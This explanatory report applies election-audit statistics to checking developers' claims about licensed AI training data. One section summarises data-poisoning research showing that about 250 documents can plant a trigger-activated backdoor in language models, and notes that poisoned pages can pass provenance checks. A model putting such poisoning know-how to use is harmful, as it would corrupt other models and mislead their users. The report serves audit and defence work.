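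How the auditor uses the records matters more than the number of assertions. An auditor who ignored the source labels and identified the origin of randomly drawn tokens from scratch, as in ballot polling, would need about 16,000 draws for a 90% chance of confirming just one of the two assertions about the web, even if the declared share were exactly right. Checking the labels against the facts, as in ballot-level comparison, takes far fewer draws. One wrong label shifts any share by at most one token, so if fewer than 1% of tokens are mislabeled, every share is within one percentage point of the total computed from the labels. A sample of 299 labels, all correct, is enough to support that 1% limit.

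The claim that the developer used nothing from collection X also fits the form, if each item scores 1 when it comes from X and 0 otherwise. But the claim is true only if the average is exactly 0. In a corpus of a billion items, a single item from X makes it false by raising the average to one billionth.

### Documents, tokens, sources and training steps

"Under 2%" means little until someone has said 2% of what. Olmo 3's developers published counts for the pool of text they collected and for the mix they trained on, so it is possible to see how much the unit matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one of the six sources had no licenses at all and the other five had no gaps. The unlicensed share would be:

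| Unit | If code were unlicensed | If science PDFs were unlicensed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the pool | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Tokens in the pool | 1.5% | 10.4% |
| Documents in the training mix | 13.6% | 2.2% |
| Tokens in the training mix | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Sources | 16.7% | 16.7% |

With a 2% limit, unlicensed code would pass in the pool and fail in the training mix, whether the share is measured in documents or tokens. The developers cut the web text nearly in half and repeated the code about three times, so code makes up a much larger share of the training mix than of the pool. The PDFs differ from the code mainly in length. They average about 9,600 tokens each in the training mix, compared with fewer than 800 for a code file, so counting documents greatly understates their share of the tokens.

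The right unit depends on who is asking. A photographers' or authors' association that licenses individual works may want a count of documents. Counting sources suits contract checks, since a small supplier's contract can be as defective as a large one's, but it gives Wikipedia the same weight as the entire web. Tokens in the training mix seem the best unit for a claim about what the model learned from.

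The proportion of unlicensed text used in training can differ between models trained on the same corpus, because some models repeat part of it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of the earlier Olmo 2 models trained the two smallest on one pass through a corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model on 1.2 passes and the largest on 1.5. Training for 1.5 passes uses half of the corpus twice. If 2% of the corpus were unlicensed, that text would make up 2.7% of the tokens in the largest model's training steps if it all lay in the repeated half, and 1.3% if it all lay in the other half. An auditor who samples training steps is therefore testing a different claim from one who samples files.

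The token isn't a fixed unit either, because each developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, works differently. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounted the Olmo 3 mix with another model's tokenizer and got 6.35 trillion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion. Code came to 0.521 trillion, or 8.2% of the total instead of the declared 6.9%. The declared share is off by more than one percentage point on this count, though nobody has misreported anything, so a claim about shares has to name the tokenizer.

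### Drawing in proportion to length

To test a claim about tokens, the auditor should sample tokens. The auditor can use the lengths in the manifest to number the tokens from first to last, pick a number at random and review the document that contains that token. A document of 100,000 tokens is then a hundred times as likely to be picked as one of 1,000.

A tiny corpus might contain 990 licensed web pages of 1,000 tokens each and ten unlicensed books of 100,000 tokens each. The books are 1% of the documents but about half of the tokens. An auditor who draws 59 documents uniformly at random will miss all ten books about 55% of the time, and might then conclude that the corpus is nearly clean. If the auditor draws 59 tokens instead, at least one will almost certainly come from a book.

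Accountants have long sampled units in proportion to the largest error each could contain, which in a financial audit is the reported dollar value of an account. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes this method and notes that election and financial audits share a difficulty, in that most errors are zero or small but a few can be large.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a financial audit method with guarantees like those of an election audit. Each transaction *i* has a weight π(*i*), its share of the total reported money, and a misstated fraction *f*(*i*) between 0 and 1 that an auditor can find only by investigating the transaction. The audit estimates *m\** = Σ π(*i*)*f*(*i*), the fraction of all the money that is misstated. If tokens replace dollars and "unlicensed"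 replaces "misstated," *m\** is the average in the license claim.

The translation is close but not exact. Shekhar and colleagues estimate *m\** to within a chosen accuracy, whereas testing the license claim only requires deciding whether the value is above or below 2%, which usually takes less work. They also draw each transaction at most once, but this difference hardly matters in a corpus of billions of documents, where drawing the same one twice is very unlikely.

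### How many clean draws a limit requires

The earlier calculation with 59 clean records works for any limit *p* on the rate of bad items. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n*, the number of clean draws, gives the zero-error rule:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The auditor rounds up. For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives:

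| Limit | Clean draws | Tokens at the limit | The same in books of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 750 billion | 7.5 million |
| 1% | 299 | 150 billion | 1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 billion | 150,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.5 billion | 15,000 |
| One book | about 450 million | 100,000 | 1 |

The developer could have trained on almost 150,000 unlicensed books and the claim would still be true, even with a limit of 0.1%. Testing that limit takes 2,995 careful reviews, but the collection is so large that a small percentage of it is still many books.

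The zero-error rule can also fail to confirm an honest developer's true claim. Suppose the limit is 1% and only 0.2% of tokens are unlicensed. The chance that 299 draws include nothing unlicensed is only 55%. Planning for 473 draws and allowing one unlicensed draw keeps the same 5% risk limit and raises the chance of confirming the claim to about 76%. A developer who expects some errors should ask for a larger sample at the start, or for one of the sequential methods that let election auditors keep drawing.

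The auditor and the developer have to settle the claim before anyone reviews the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prohibit using the same reviewed items to shape a claim and then to certify it. If the sample turns up three unlicensed cookbooks and the developer responds by removing all cookbooks, the auditor has to draw a new sample from the revised corpus, and can't just drop those three from the results and declare the rest clean.

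The formula also assumes that reviewers never mistake a bad item for a good one. If they catch only 80% of unlicensed documents, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the auditor needs 373 clean draws instead of 299. The auditor can make this correction only if they know how often reviewers miss bad items, which is probably easier to measure for copied text than for forged paperwork.

### The precedent in fairness audits

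Risk-limiting methods from elections have also been used in AI, to test whether software treats groups of people fairly. *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, applies them to the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favored group's. The thesis uses real employment datasets from New York City's Local Law 144. According to *Auditing Work* (2024), that law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year.

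The thesis's audits caught every violation. When there were several groups to compare, they confirmed fairness after sampling 66% of the data on average. Nobody could review two-thirds of a training corpus, but the percentage may reflect the size of the hiring datasets more than the method, because the number of draws depends mostly on the margin.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of imaginary gambler but reverses the burden of proof. Its gambler bets against the hypothesis that the model is fair, so the 5% limits the chance of accusing a fair model, not the chance of clearing an unfair one. An auditor who tested the license claim this way could draw ten documents, find nothing wrong and not reject the claim, even though ten clean draws would happen 82% of the time if 2% of tokens were unlicensed. In a risk-limiting audit, the auditor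 has to presume the claim is false until the sample rules that out.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, come closer to what a data claim needs, because they allow a small disparity and test whether the model stays within it. Their auditor stops when it finds enough evidence of compliance or violation, or when the query budget runs out. Models whose disparity was near the allowed limit often got no verdict. The stopping thresholds also have no exact finite-sample guarantee, so they couldn't serve as a risk limit without further work.

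All of these auditors can observe a hiring tool's decisions directly, but a data auditor can't learn a document's license by querying a model. The precedent therefore gives much stronger support for applying the same statistical methods to training data than for relying on the evidence a data auditor would have.

### Why sampling can't show absence

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many malicious documents it takes to plant one. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained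 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautioned that this behavior was simple and low-stakes and that larger models might differ. Later experiments suggest that the problem is broader. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful behavior and still found some effect when poisoned text made up 0.0005% of the corpus. *SilentCall* (2026) studied the later fine-tuning stage and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but the attack took roughly 750 to 1,000 examples.

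The dangerous number of poisoned documents stays about the same as the corpus grows, so an auditor needs a larger sample to find one. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 documents hidden among 500 million, the auditor needs about 6 million draws. At an hour each, reviewing them would take around 3,000 years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognize the poisoned document. A poisoned web page can have an accurate provenance record, with the right address, date and license, so a review that checks only the record would pass it.

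Choosing documents more cleverly doesn't make it practical to rule out a few hidden ones in a large corpus. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study searches that leave some items unread, as in legal discovery, and ask how many of those a person must check to be confident that few relevant ones remain. They prove that ruling out *m* hidden items among *N* takes on the order of *N*/*m* checks, even if the auditor uses everything found so far to pick each item. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of error and wants a 95% chance of success when nothing is hidden. Ruling out 250 hidden documents among 500 million then takes at least 1.8 million checks on average. Ruling out a single one takes at least 450 million, or 90% of the corpus.

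The proof concerns people checking items one at a time. It doesn't rule out using software to search every document for a known passage. A claim that no page from X is present needs that kind of search, and so does a claim that a corpus contains no poisoned documents or no private medical files, if software can recognize them. Sampling suits claims about rates, such as the share of tokens with no license or the wrong source label, provided the limit isn't tiny.

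A developer can make some claims of absence testable by stating them as rates. Suppose a pirate library holds 200,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Using all of it would put 20 billion tokens into the corpus, or 0.13% of 15 trillion. About 2,250 draws with none from the library would rule that out at a 5% risk limit. The same draws would provide almost no evidence about whether the developer used one particular novel, and none about books missing from the manifest.

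## Making sure the list of training data is complete

A sample drawn from the developer's manifest can only contain items that the developer listed. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 5% of them (750 billion) came from pirated books missing from the manifest. Every listed item has a valid license. The developer claims that fewer than 2% of the tokens are unlicensed, and the auditor draws 149 tokens from the manifest, the number of clean draws that the zero-error rule requires for a 2% limit. All 149 are clean. The P-value is just under 5%, so the auditor confirms the claim, even though the unlicensed tokens exceed the 2% limit by 450 billion.

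The 5% risk limit holds only if every token the model trained on had its proper chance of selection. The pirated books had no chance, so the real probability of confirming this false claim is 100%, however large the sample. The auditor therefore needs to know the total amount of training data from a source other than the manifest.

### How election auditors allow for missing ballots

Elections can fail in the same way. In an example adapted from Fuller and colleagues, 100 people vote, 49 for Alice and 51 for Bob. If the voting system leaves out the records of four of Bob's ballots, Alice appears to win by 49 to 47. All 96 remaining records match their ballots, so an auditor who samples from the records will never find an error.

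Election auditors rely on an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, which has to come from outside the voting machines. The number of registered voters is a loose limit. Counting the signatures in the pollbooks, where voters sign in, gives a much tighter one.

*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* explains what to do when the upper limit on the number of ballots is higher than the manifest's total. Suppose the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and the pollbooks show 23,000 voters. The auditor adds an imaginary container of 629 ballots and draws numbers from 1 to 23,000. If a number is above 22,371, there is no ballot to find, so the auditor assumes the worst case, as with any other missing ballot. In a comparison audit, the worst case is a two-vote overstatement. The auditor needs to know only the largest number of ballots that could be missing from the manifest,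 not the actual number.

The method has limits. If enough ballots are missing to change the outcome, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation and a full check of the manifest. They suspect ballot-box stuffing if the manifest lists more ballots than people cast, and they offer no statistical remedy for that case.

### Weighing ballots and counting a few batches

The usual way to get a trustworthy manifest is to count every ballot by hand. Fuller and colleagues estimate from a model that this would take nearly 14,000 hours for California's 16 million ballots. They propose combining an exact but untrusted figure with a rough estimate that auditors can trust.

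The rough estimate comes from weighing each batch of ballots or measuring the height of the stack. The exact figure comes from the tabulator, the machine that counted the votes. The procedure has three steps:

1. The auditors compare the two figures for every batch. In the paper's main setting, each rough estimate must be within about 4.9% of the truth, and each tabulator figure within 4.9% of the estimate. Together these conditions keep every tabulator figure within 10% of the truth.
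2. They draw batches at random, with larger batches more likely to come up, and count the ballots in each by hand.
3. If any count differs from the tabulator's figure by more than a small tolerance, the audit ends as inconclusive. Otherwise the auditors go on to sample ballots.

Weighing limits the error in any one batch, and the auditors use hand counts to limit how many batches can be wrong. Let *p* be the share of ballots in batches outside the tolerance, δ the tolerance and Δ the 10% bound. The true total can then exceed the tabulator's total by at most (1 − *p*)δ + *p*Δ. If *p* is 5% and the tolerance is practically zero, this limit is 0.5%. The auditors can support a limit on *p* as they would a limit on bad records, by drawing enough correct batches in a row.

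For California at a 3% margin, the auditors would count about 21,000 ballots to check the manifest. The comparison sample would rise from 263 ballots to 836, because the auditors must reserve part of the margin and risk limit for errors in the manifest. The whole audit would take 32 hours, and a full count would make it take about 438 times as long. That factor is 27 for a polling audit, and 41 for a comparison audit when the margin is 0.5%.

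These savings come from a model of the work that assumes times such as 3.11 seconds to stack and count one ballot. The guarantee also requires a trusted estimate for every batch, so it doesn't cover a box that nobody knows about. In a batch of 100 ballots, the tabulator's figure has to be exactly right, so one accidental miscount can leave a correct result unconfirmed.

Comparison audits need only an upper limit on the total number of ballots, so auditors who already have a tight limit can skip the batch counts and keep the sample at 263. A data auditor who checks records against facts similarly needs a trusted upper limit on the number of tokens.

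Auditors who start from the paper ballots also have to watch for repeated identifiers. In the extreme case, someone could print one identifier on all of Alice's ballots and another on all of Bob's. Two accurate records would then match every ballot in the box.

In Fuller and colleagues' test, the auditors stop if any identifier in the sample is blank or appears twice. Repeats show up in fairly small samples for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. But a large state still requires a large sample. For California at a 1% margin, the test needs about 120,000 ballots, whereas polling needs about 89,000.

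A developer could do something similar by attaching one clean provenance record to thousands of different files. This is easier to catch than in an election because a computer can compare every identifier and fingerprint in the corpus, but only for files that the developer has handed over.

### Estimating tokens from computing power

Training has no pollbook, but it does use a measurable amount of computing power. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the standard approximation:

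*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, *N* the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only the active ones. An auditor who knows *C* and *N* can estimate *D* by dividing *C* by 6*N*.

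The auditor can count the parameters in the finished model but has to calculate *C* from the hardware. *C* is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the length of the run, and their utilization (the fraction of peak speed they achieved). Utilization is typically between 20% and 60%. If an auditor measures utilization as 40% and is off by one percentage point, the token estimate changes by 2.5%, which exceeds a 2% limit.

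The formula adds its own error. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a calculation that allows for long texts. An auditor who divided the larger figure by 6*N* would get 16.7 trillion tokens instead of the 15.6 trillion that the smaller figure gives, and would then look for 1.1 trillion tokens that never existed. The longer calculation avoids this mistake, but the developer would have to supply details of the training texts.

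Regulators can accept much larger errors. The EU asks for estimates within 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That may be accurate enough to decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the law presumes systemic risk. But a 30% error on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 4.5 trillion tokens.

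Even a large pirated collection could go undetected within these errors. The library of 200,000 books from the earlier example contains 20 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization, training on the whole library would take those chips about two hours of a run lasting more than two months.

### Who else could count

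An estimate also has to come from someone other than the developer. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator can compare figures based on chips, parameters and energy use, but can't reliably expose fraud this way if the developer supplied all of them. Cloud companies keep their own billing and performance records, which give an upper limit on the size of a run. An auditor needs an upper limit, but this one may be far above the true size. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked.

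Storage logs could be much more precise. Training programs commonly read each token as a number of fixed length, so an auditor can convert the number of bytes read directly into tokens. At four bytes per token, for example, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes. But if the developer runs the storage system, its log is precise but untrusted, like the tabulator's figure. Network logs record what entered the data center, including all the raw web pages that the developer later filtered out, so they are a poor way to count training tokens. They might still reveal a very large download that the developer never mentioned.

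A power meter outside the developer's control could reveal a training run the developer hadn't declared. Chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and in large training runs this cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for that rhythm in simulated power readings. With a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator wasn't trying to hide.

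They also tried eight ways of hiding, and only extreme variation in the work done at each step defeated the detector. This variation concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way also took 93% to 267% more computing power. However, the meter detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off, and it doesn't show which texts the model trained on.

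Another approach is to account for how chips were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a data center's operator shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. The operator doesn't have to account for chips whose connections to other chips are too slow for a large run. An auditor could use the same reasoning to set an upper bound on how many unlisted tokens a model might have trained on.

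*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more ambitious design. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, and developers would have to match each copy to a stored record of a training run, including its data. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could keep a secret stock. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and Erben and colleagues say that the technology for such a system isn't available yet.

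Companies that license data to developers have useful records too. A news archive, for example, can tell an auditor how many articles it delivered, and the auditor can check that they all appear in the manifest. This could expose a missing source, but only if the auditor knows which companies to ask. These records also can't establish the total amount of training data, because there are no delivery records for pages a developer scraped or pirated.

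In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public body that would supply training data to developers. They suggest using its delivery records to check whether the amount of data each developer requested is consistent with how well its model performs. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. A model that performs much better than expected from its declared data may also have been trained on undeclared data. But better training methods or cleaner text can also improve performance, so a discrepancy is a reason to investigate but can't establish how many tokens the developer used.

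### Repeated passes, discarded runs and synthetic data

Even a perfect measurement of the computing power used in training wouldn't directly give the length of the list, because a model can process the same data more than once. A model that makes one and a half passes through 4 trillion tokens processes 6 trillion. The auditor therefore has to multiply each source's token count by its declared number of passes before comparing totals.

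A dishonest developer could take advantage of this. Suppose it declares four passes through a source of 500 billion tokens, or 2 trillion tokens of training, but makes only two passes and uses the computing power it saved to train on 1 trillion tokens of pirated books. The total still matches. Election officials face the same problem if someone swaps ballots without changing their number, so Bañuelos and Stark leave it to the compliance audit to rule out substitution. An auditor of training data would need evidence of which data the developer used during the run, and replaying parts of the run is one way to get it.

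Discarded runs make the hardware total higher than the amount of computation that produced the final weights. Developers train small models to test their settings, and they sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint after something goes wrong, discarding the training done since then. An auditor who applies the worst-case rule has to count any unexplained chip time as unlisted training, so an honest developer should keep records of its discarded runs. The auditor should check those records too, since a developer could describe a secret run as a failed experiment.

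Synthetic data can make an auditor overestimate the number of training tokens, because generating it also takes computing power. EU compute totals include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. If a developer generates 3 trillion tokens with a model of the same size as the one being trained, an auditor who divides the compute total by 6*N*, where *N* is the number of parameters, will count about 1 trillion training tokens too many.

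Synthetic text can make a complete list of training data misleading. A developer could have another model rewrite pirated books, then list every rewritten page accurately as synthetic text. Erben and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text and which model wrote it. A claim about where training data came from should therefore specify whether it covers the material used to produce any synthetic text.

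### How accurate the total has to be

Suppose the auditor has dealt with all of these complications. The manifest, adjusted for repeated passes, contains 15 trillion tokens, and a trusted upper limit on the total is 1.5% higher. Nobody can explain the difference, so the auditor assumes that all the extra tokens exist and are unlicensed. This uses up 1.5 percentage points of the 2% limit, and about 0.5% remains for errors among the listed tokens. The number of clean draws required rises from 149 to about 598. (The exact remainder is 0.53% of the list, which would bring the number down to 564.)

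| Possible excess over the list | Left for listed tokens | Clean draws at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 199 |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10% | Nothing | No sample is large enough |

The auditor could instead follow the election procedure and add imaginary items to the manifest, counting each one drawn as unlicensed. With the same 1.5% gap, about 1.5% of draws would then fail even if every listed token had a license. The auditor would need more than 5,000 draws to have a 90% chance of showing that the overall rate is below 2%. Subtracting the gap first takes far fewer draws. Fuller and colleagues also got better results in comparison audits when they removed the imaginary records and adjusted the margin instead.

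The last row of the table is the most important for training data. If the independent estimate agrees with the manifest but could be 10% too low, the model may have trained on 1.5 trillion unlisted tokens. The auditor then can't confirm a 2% limit, even after reviewing every item in the manifest. An error of 10% would be a good result for a method based on computing power.

Fuller and colleagues' design might get around this if auditors treat segments of training as batches of ballots. Suppose trusted records guarantee that no segment's true token count is more than 10% above the declared one. The auditor draws 74 segments at random, in proportion to their declared size, establishes the exact count in each and finds no discrepancy. The auditor can then conclude, with a 2.5% risk of error, that at most 5% of the declared tokens are in segments with wrong counts. Each of those counts is at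 most 10% too low, so the total is at most 0.5% too low. That leaves 1.5% for the listed tokens, and 245 clean draws from them would confirm the claim with the remaining 2.5% of risk.

This calculation is an extrapolation from elections, and it depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The auditor has to count a segment's tokens without relying on the developer, which is harder than counting a box of paper ballots. The trusted records also have to cover every segment, including any training before the first declared checkpoint or after the last. To check for earlier training, Chan and colleagues suggest a statistical test that can show whether the initial weights look random, as they should if there was none. To guard against later training, they suggest that a cloud company with a hash of the final weights can refuse to run a different model. Even an auditor with exact counts would not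 detect that a developer had swapped one text for another of the same length.

### What came to light in *Kadrey v. Meta*

A lawsuit against Meta shows how investigators can find an undisclosed source without measuring the total. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, sued the company for training its Llama models on their books without permission. Meta's paper on Llama 2 had described the training data as a mix from publicly available sources, without naming them. The evidence before the court showed that Meta had downloaded books for training from "shadow libraries," which offer books for free whether or not they are under copyright. These included Library Genesis (LibGen) and Anna's Archive, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

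The evidence was mostly about what people at Meta had done and discussed. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces a passage from the court's order that cites the plaintiffs' exhibits. According to the plaintiffs, Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to see whether its books made good training data. It later compared its downloads with publishers' catalogs to decide whether licenses were still worth pursuing. Legal Newsline reports that Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, and that the company gave up on licensing after downloading LibGen.

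The Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers, says Meta downloaded hundreds of terabytes from these libraries and that the court found at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books among the downloads. The court nevertheless ruled in June 2025 that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. The dispute over whether Meta also distributed books while downloading them was still going on in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

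An auditor working inside a company could ask for the same kinds of evidence, such as download logs, internal messages and license negotiations that ended suddenly. Employees may also know about sources that aren't in the manifest, and Erben and colleagues recommend protecting those who come forward. This evidence can prove that a list is incomplete. But nobody knows how likely a search of company files is to turn up a hidden source, so an auditor who finds nothing still can't quantify how much data might be missing.

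## Cheap checks on the whole corpus and the finished model

Once an auditor has a list of the training data and a limit on what it may leave out, software can scan every file on the list and query the finished model for traces of its training data. Both checks cost little per item, but they are less direct than a ballot-polling election audit, in which a person reads the vote itself on each sampled ballot. The only uncertainty in that audit comes from the random draw, which the auditor controls. A program that labels a page "probably news" gives only a proxy for the fact in question. Running it on the whole corpus removes the sampling error but does not reduce the proxy's own error.

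The auditor therefore needs to know whether a check yields a valid P-value or only a reason to look closer.

### Scanning the declared files

The simplest scan compares file hashes. If a record names a public dataset, the auditor can download it, hash every file and look for the same hashes among the developer's files. This takes one pass over the data, but it misses files the developer has changed, even slightly. For example, removing the menus from a web page changes its hash, even if the article's text stays the same.

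*Datasig*, a tool from the software security company Trail of Bits, compares two datasets when neither side can hand over its files. It uses MinHash, which in effect shuffles the hashes of all the items in a dataset in 400 different ways and keeps the first hash from each shuffle. For each shuffle, the chance that two datasets have the same first hash equals the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. The proportion of matches among the 400 therefore estimates the overlap, with an error of about five percentage points. When Trail of Bits tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, it estimated a 52.5% overlap, and the true figure was 50%.

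An auditor could turn this estimate into a P-value. If the overlap were 99.25% or less, the chance of 400 matches out of 400 would be at most 4.9%. A perfect match therefore supports an overlap above 99.25% at a 5% risk limit, provided the auditor picks the shuffles at random after both sides have finalized their files. But a developer that had added 0.1% more items to a public dataset would still get a perfect match about two times in three.

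Tallies cost even less. A program can add up tokens by web domain and collection date and compare the totals with the declared shares. It counts everything, so there is no sampling error and no need for a P-value. It can also find contradictions, such as a page with a 2023 collection date that mentions the result of a 2025 election. But the tally relies on the developer's labels. If the developer recorded a million scraped articles as a licensed archive, the tally will count them as licensed.

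An auditor needs a text search to look for particular works. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in documents they hoped were new to a model, and had to discard 156 of those documents. *OLMo-Detect* used an index of each model's full training corpus to measure what fraction of a text's 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive tokens, appeared in the corpus. It rejected texts with 20% or more, whereas an earlier benchmark allowed up to 80%. The texts it accepted as unseen still shared 5.3% of their 13-grams with the corpus on average. Some overlap is therefore normal, and the auditor has to choose a threshold.

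To measure how often a search misses copied text, the auditor can plant known passages in a copy of the corpus and count how many the search finds. Reading a random sample of the search's hits gives an estimate of the false alarm rate. Neither test measures how often the search misses paraphrases or translations unless the auditor plants those too.

Classifiers can estimate things that a search can't, such as a text's likely source or date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a classifier that used only which words a Wikipedia article contained. It correctly identified 94.7% of articles from before 2017 and misclassified 5% of articles from after 2023 as older ones.

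Suppose a license classifier were equally accurate, and 1% of a corpus were unlicensed. It would flag 94.7% of the unlicensed documents and 5% of the licensed ones, or 5.9% of the corpus. Only about one flagged document in six would be unlicensed, and a true claim that at most 2% of the corpus is unlicensed would appear false. A larger corpus wouldn't reduce this error. Developers measure a classifier's error rates on labeled test documents, but a classifier that does well on news may do badly on recipes. An auditor therefore needs to correct the estimate using a reviewed sample from the corpus itself. A license classifier can find copyright notices and recognize a publisher's style, but it can't establish what permission the developer had, since the same text can carry different terms on different websites.

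### How membership inference scores a text

Even a perfect scan of the files can't show that the developer trained on them, so auditors can also test the finished model using membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it, and training on the text raises those probabilities. The basic score is the average log-probability per token, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

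Standard contract clauses also score high, whether or not the model trained on that contract, because they are easy to predict. Researchers correct for this in several ways. One method compares the model's score with how much the compression program zlib can shrink the text. Another, Min-K%, averages the scores of only the least probable tokens. The most powerful methods subtract the score that a reference model gives the text. The reference model is similar to the model under audit but didn't train on the text.

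Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For an accusation about a single text, a more useful figure is the share of training texts the method identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of unseen ones.

*SoK* (2024), a review of the field, cites promising early AUCs of 0.74 for LLaMA-30B on Wikipedia articles and 0.88 for GPT-3 on copyrighted books. But the researchers chose their texts after the models came out, using older texts as "seen" and texts from after the training cutoff as "unseen." Newer texts mention newer events, so a method could tell the groups apart without detecting any effect of training.

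*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem by replacing the "seen" articles with older Wikipedia articles that the model had not trained on. Min-K% still distinguished them from the newer articles, which were also unseen, with an AUC of 0.7. On the same benchmark, the word-based classifier that Wang and colleagues describe had beaten the best attack without using the model at all. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) also traced apparent successes to differences in date. In most of its tests, on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the attacks barely beat guessing.

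### Fairer tests

Wang and colleagues found a way to get unseen texts comparable to the training texts. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts a model processes just before a checkpoint are of the same kind as those it processes just after, but at the checkpoint it has trained on only the first group. Memorization tests on checkpoints rely on the same fact. Wang and colleagues tried six attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and none did significantly better than guessing at any size up to 2.8 billion parameters.

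Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the attacks had been too weak. They trained over 4,000 reference models, more than any routine audit could justify. Even so, with ordinary training on one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for their largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Repetition made detection easier. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

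*OLMo-Detect* tested 18 methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters, using two groups of texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, higher than Wang and colleagues found, but curated math problems raised the average because they were much easier to detect than other text. The zlib method averaged 0.59 on the main stage of training. *OLMo-Detect* didn't match the texts for difficulty, which directly affects these scores. When it deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42.

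Banaei and colleagues controlled for difficulty as well. They took OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and reran the last 50 billion tokens of its training before chat tuning. They kept the data and its order the same, except where they inserted new documents. They had 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length, source and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The model from the original run, which had no insertions, served as the reference model.

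The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document in each pair was added to the training data once. Training on a document raised the average probability of its tokens by about 2.2% relative to its partner. The added document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But it varied so much between documents that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the method identified only 3.8% of the added ones. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. If 0.2% of the candidates had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the basic score would be false alarms.

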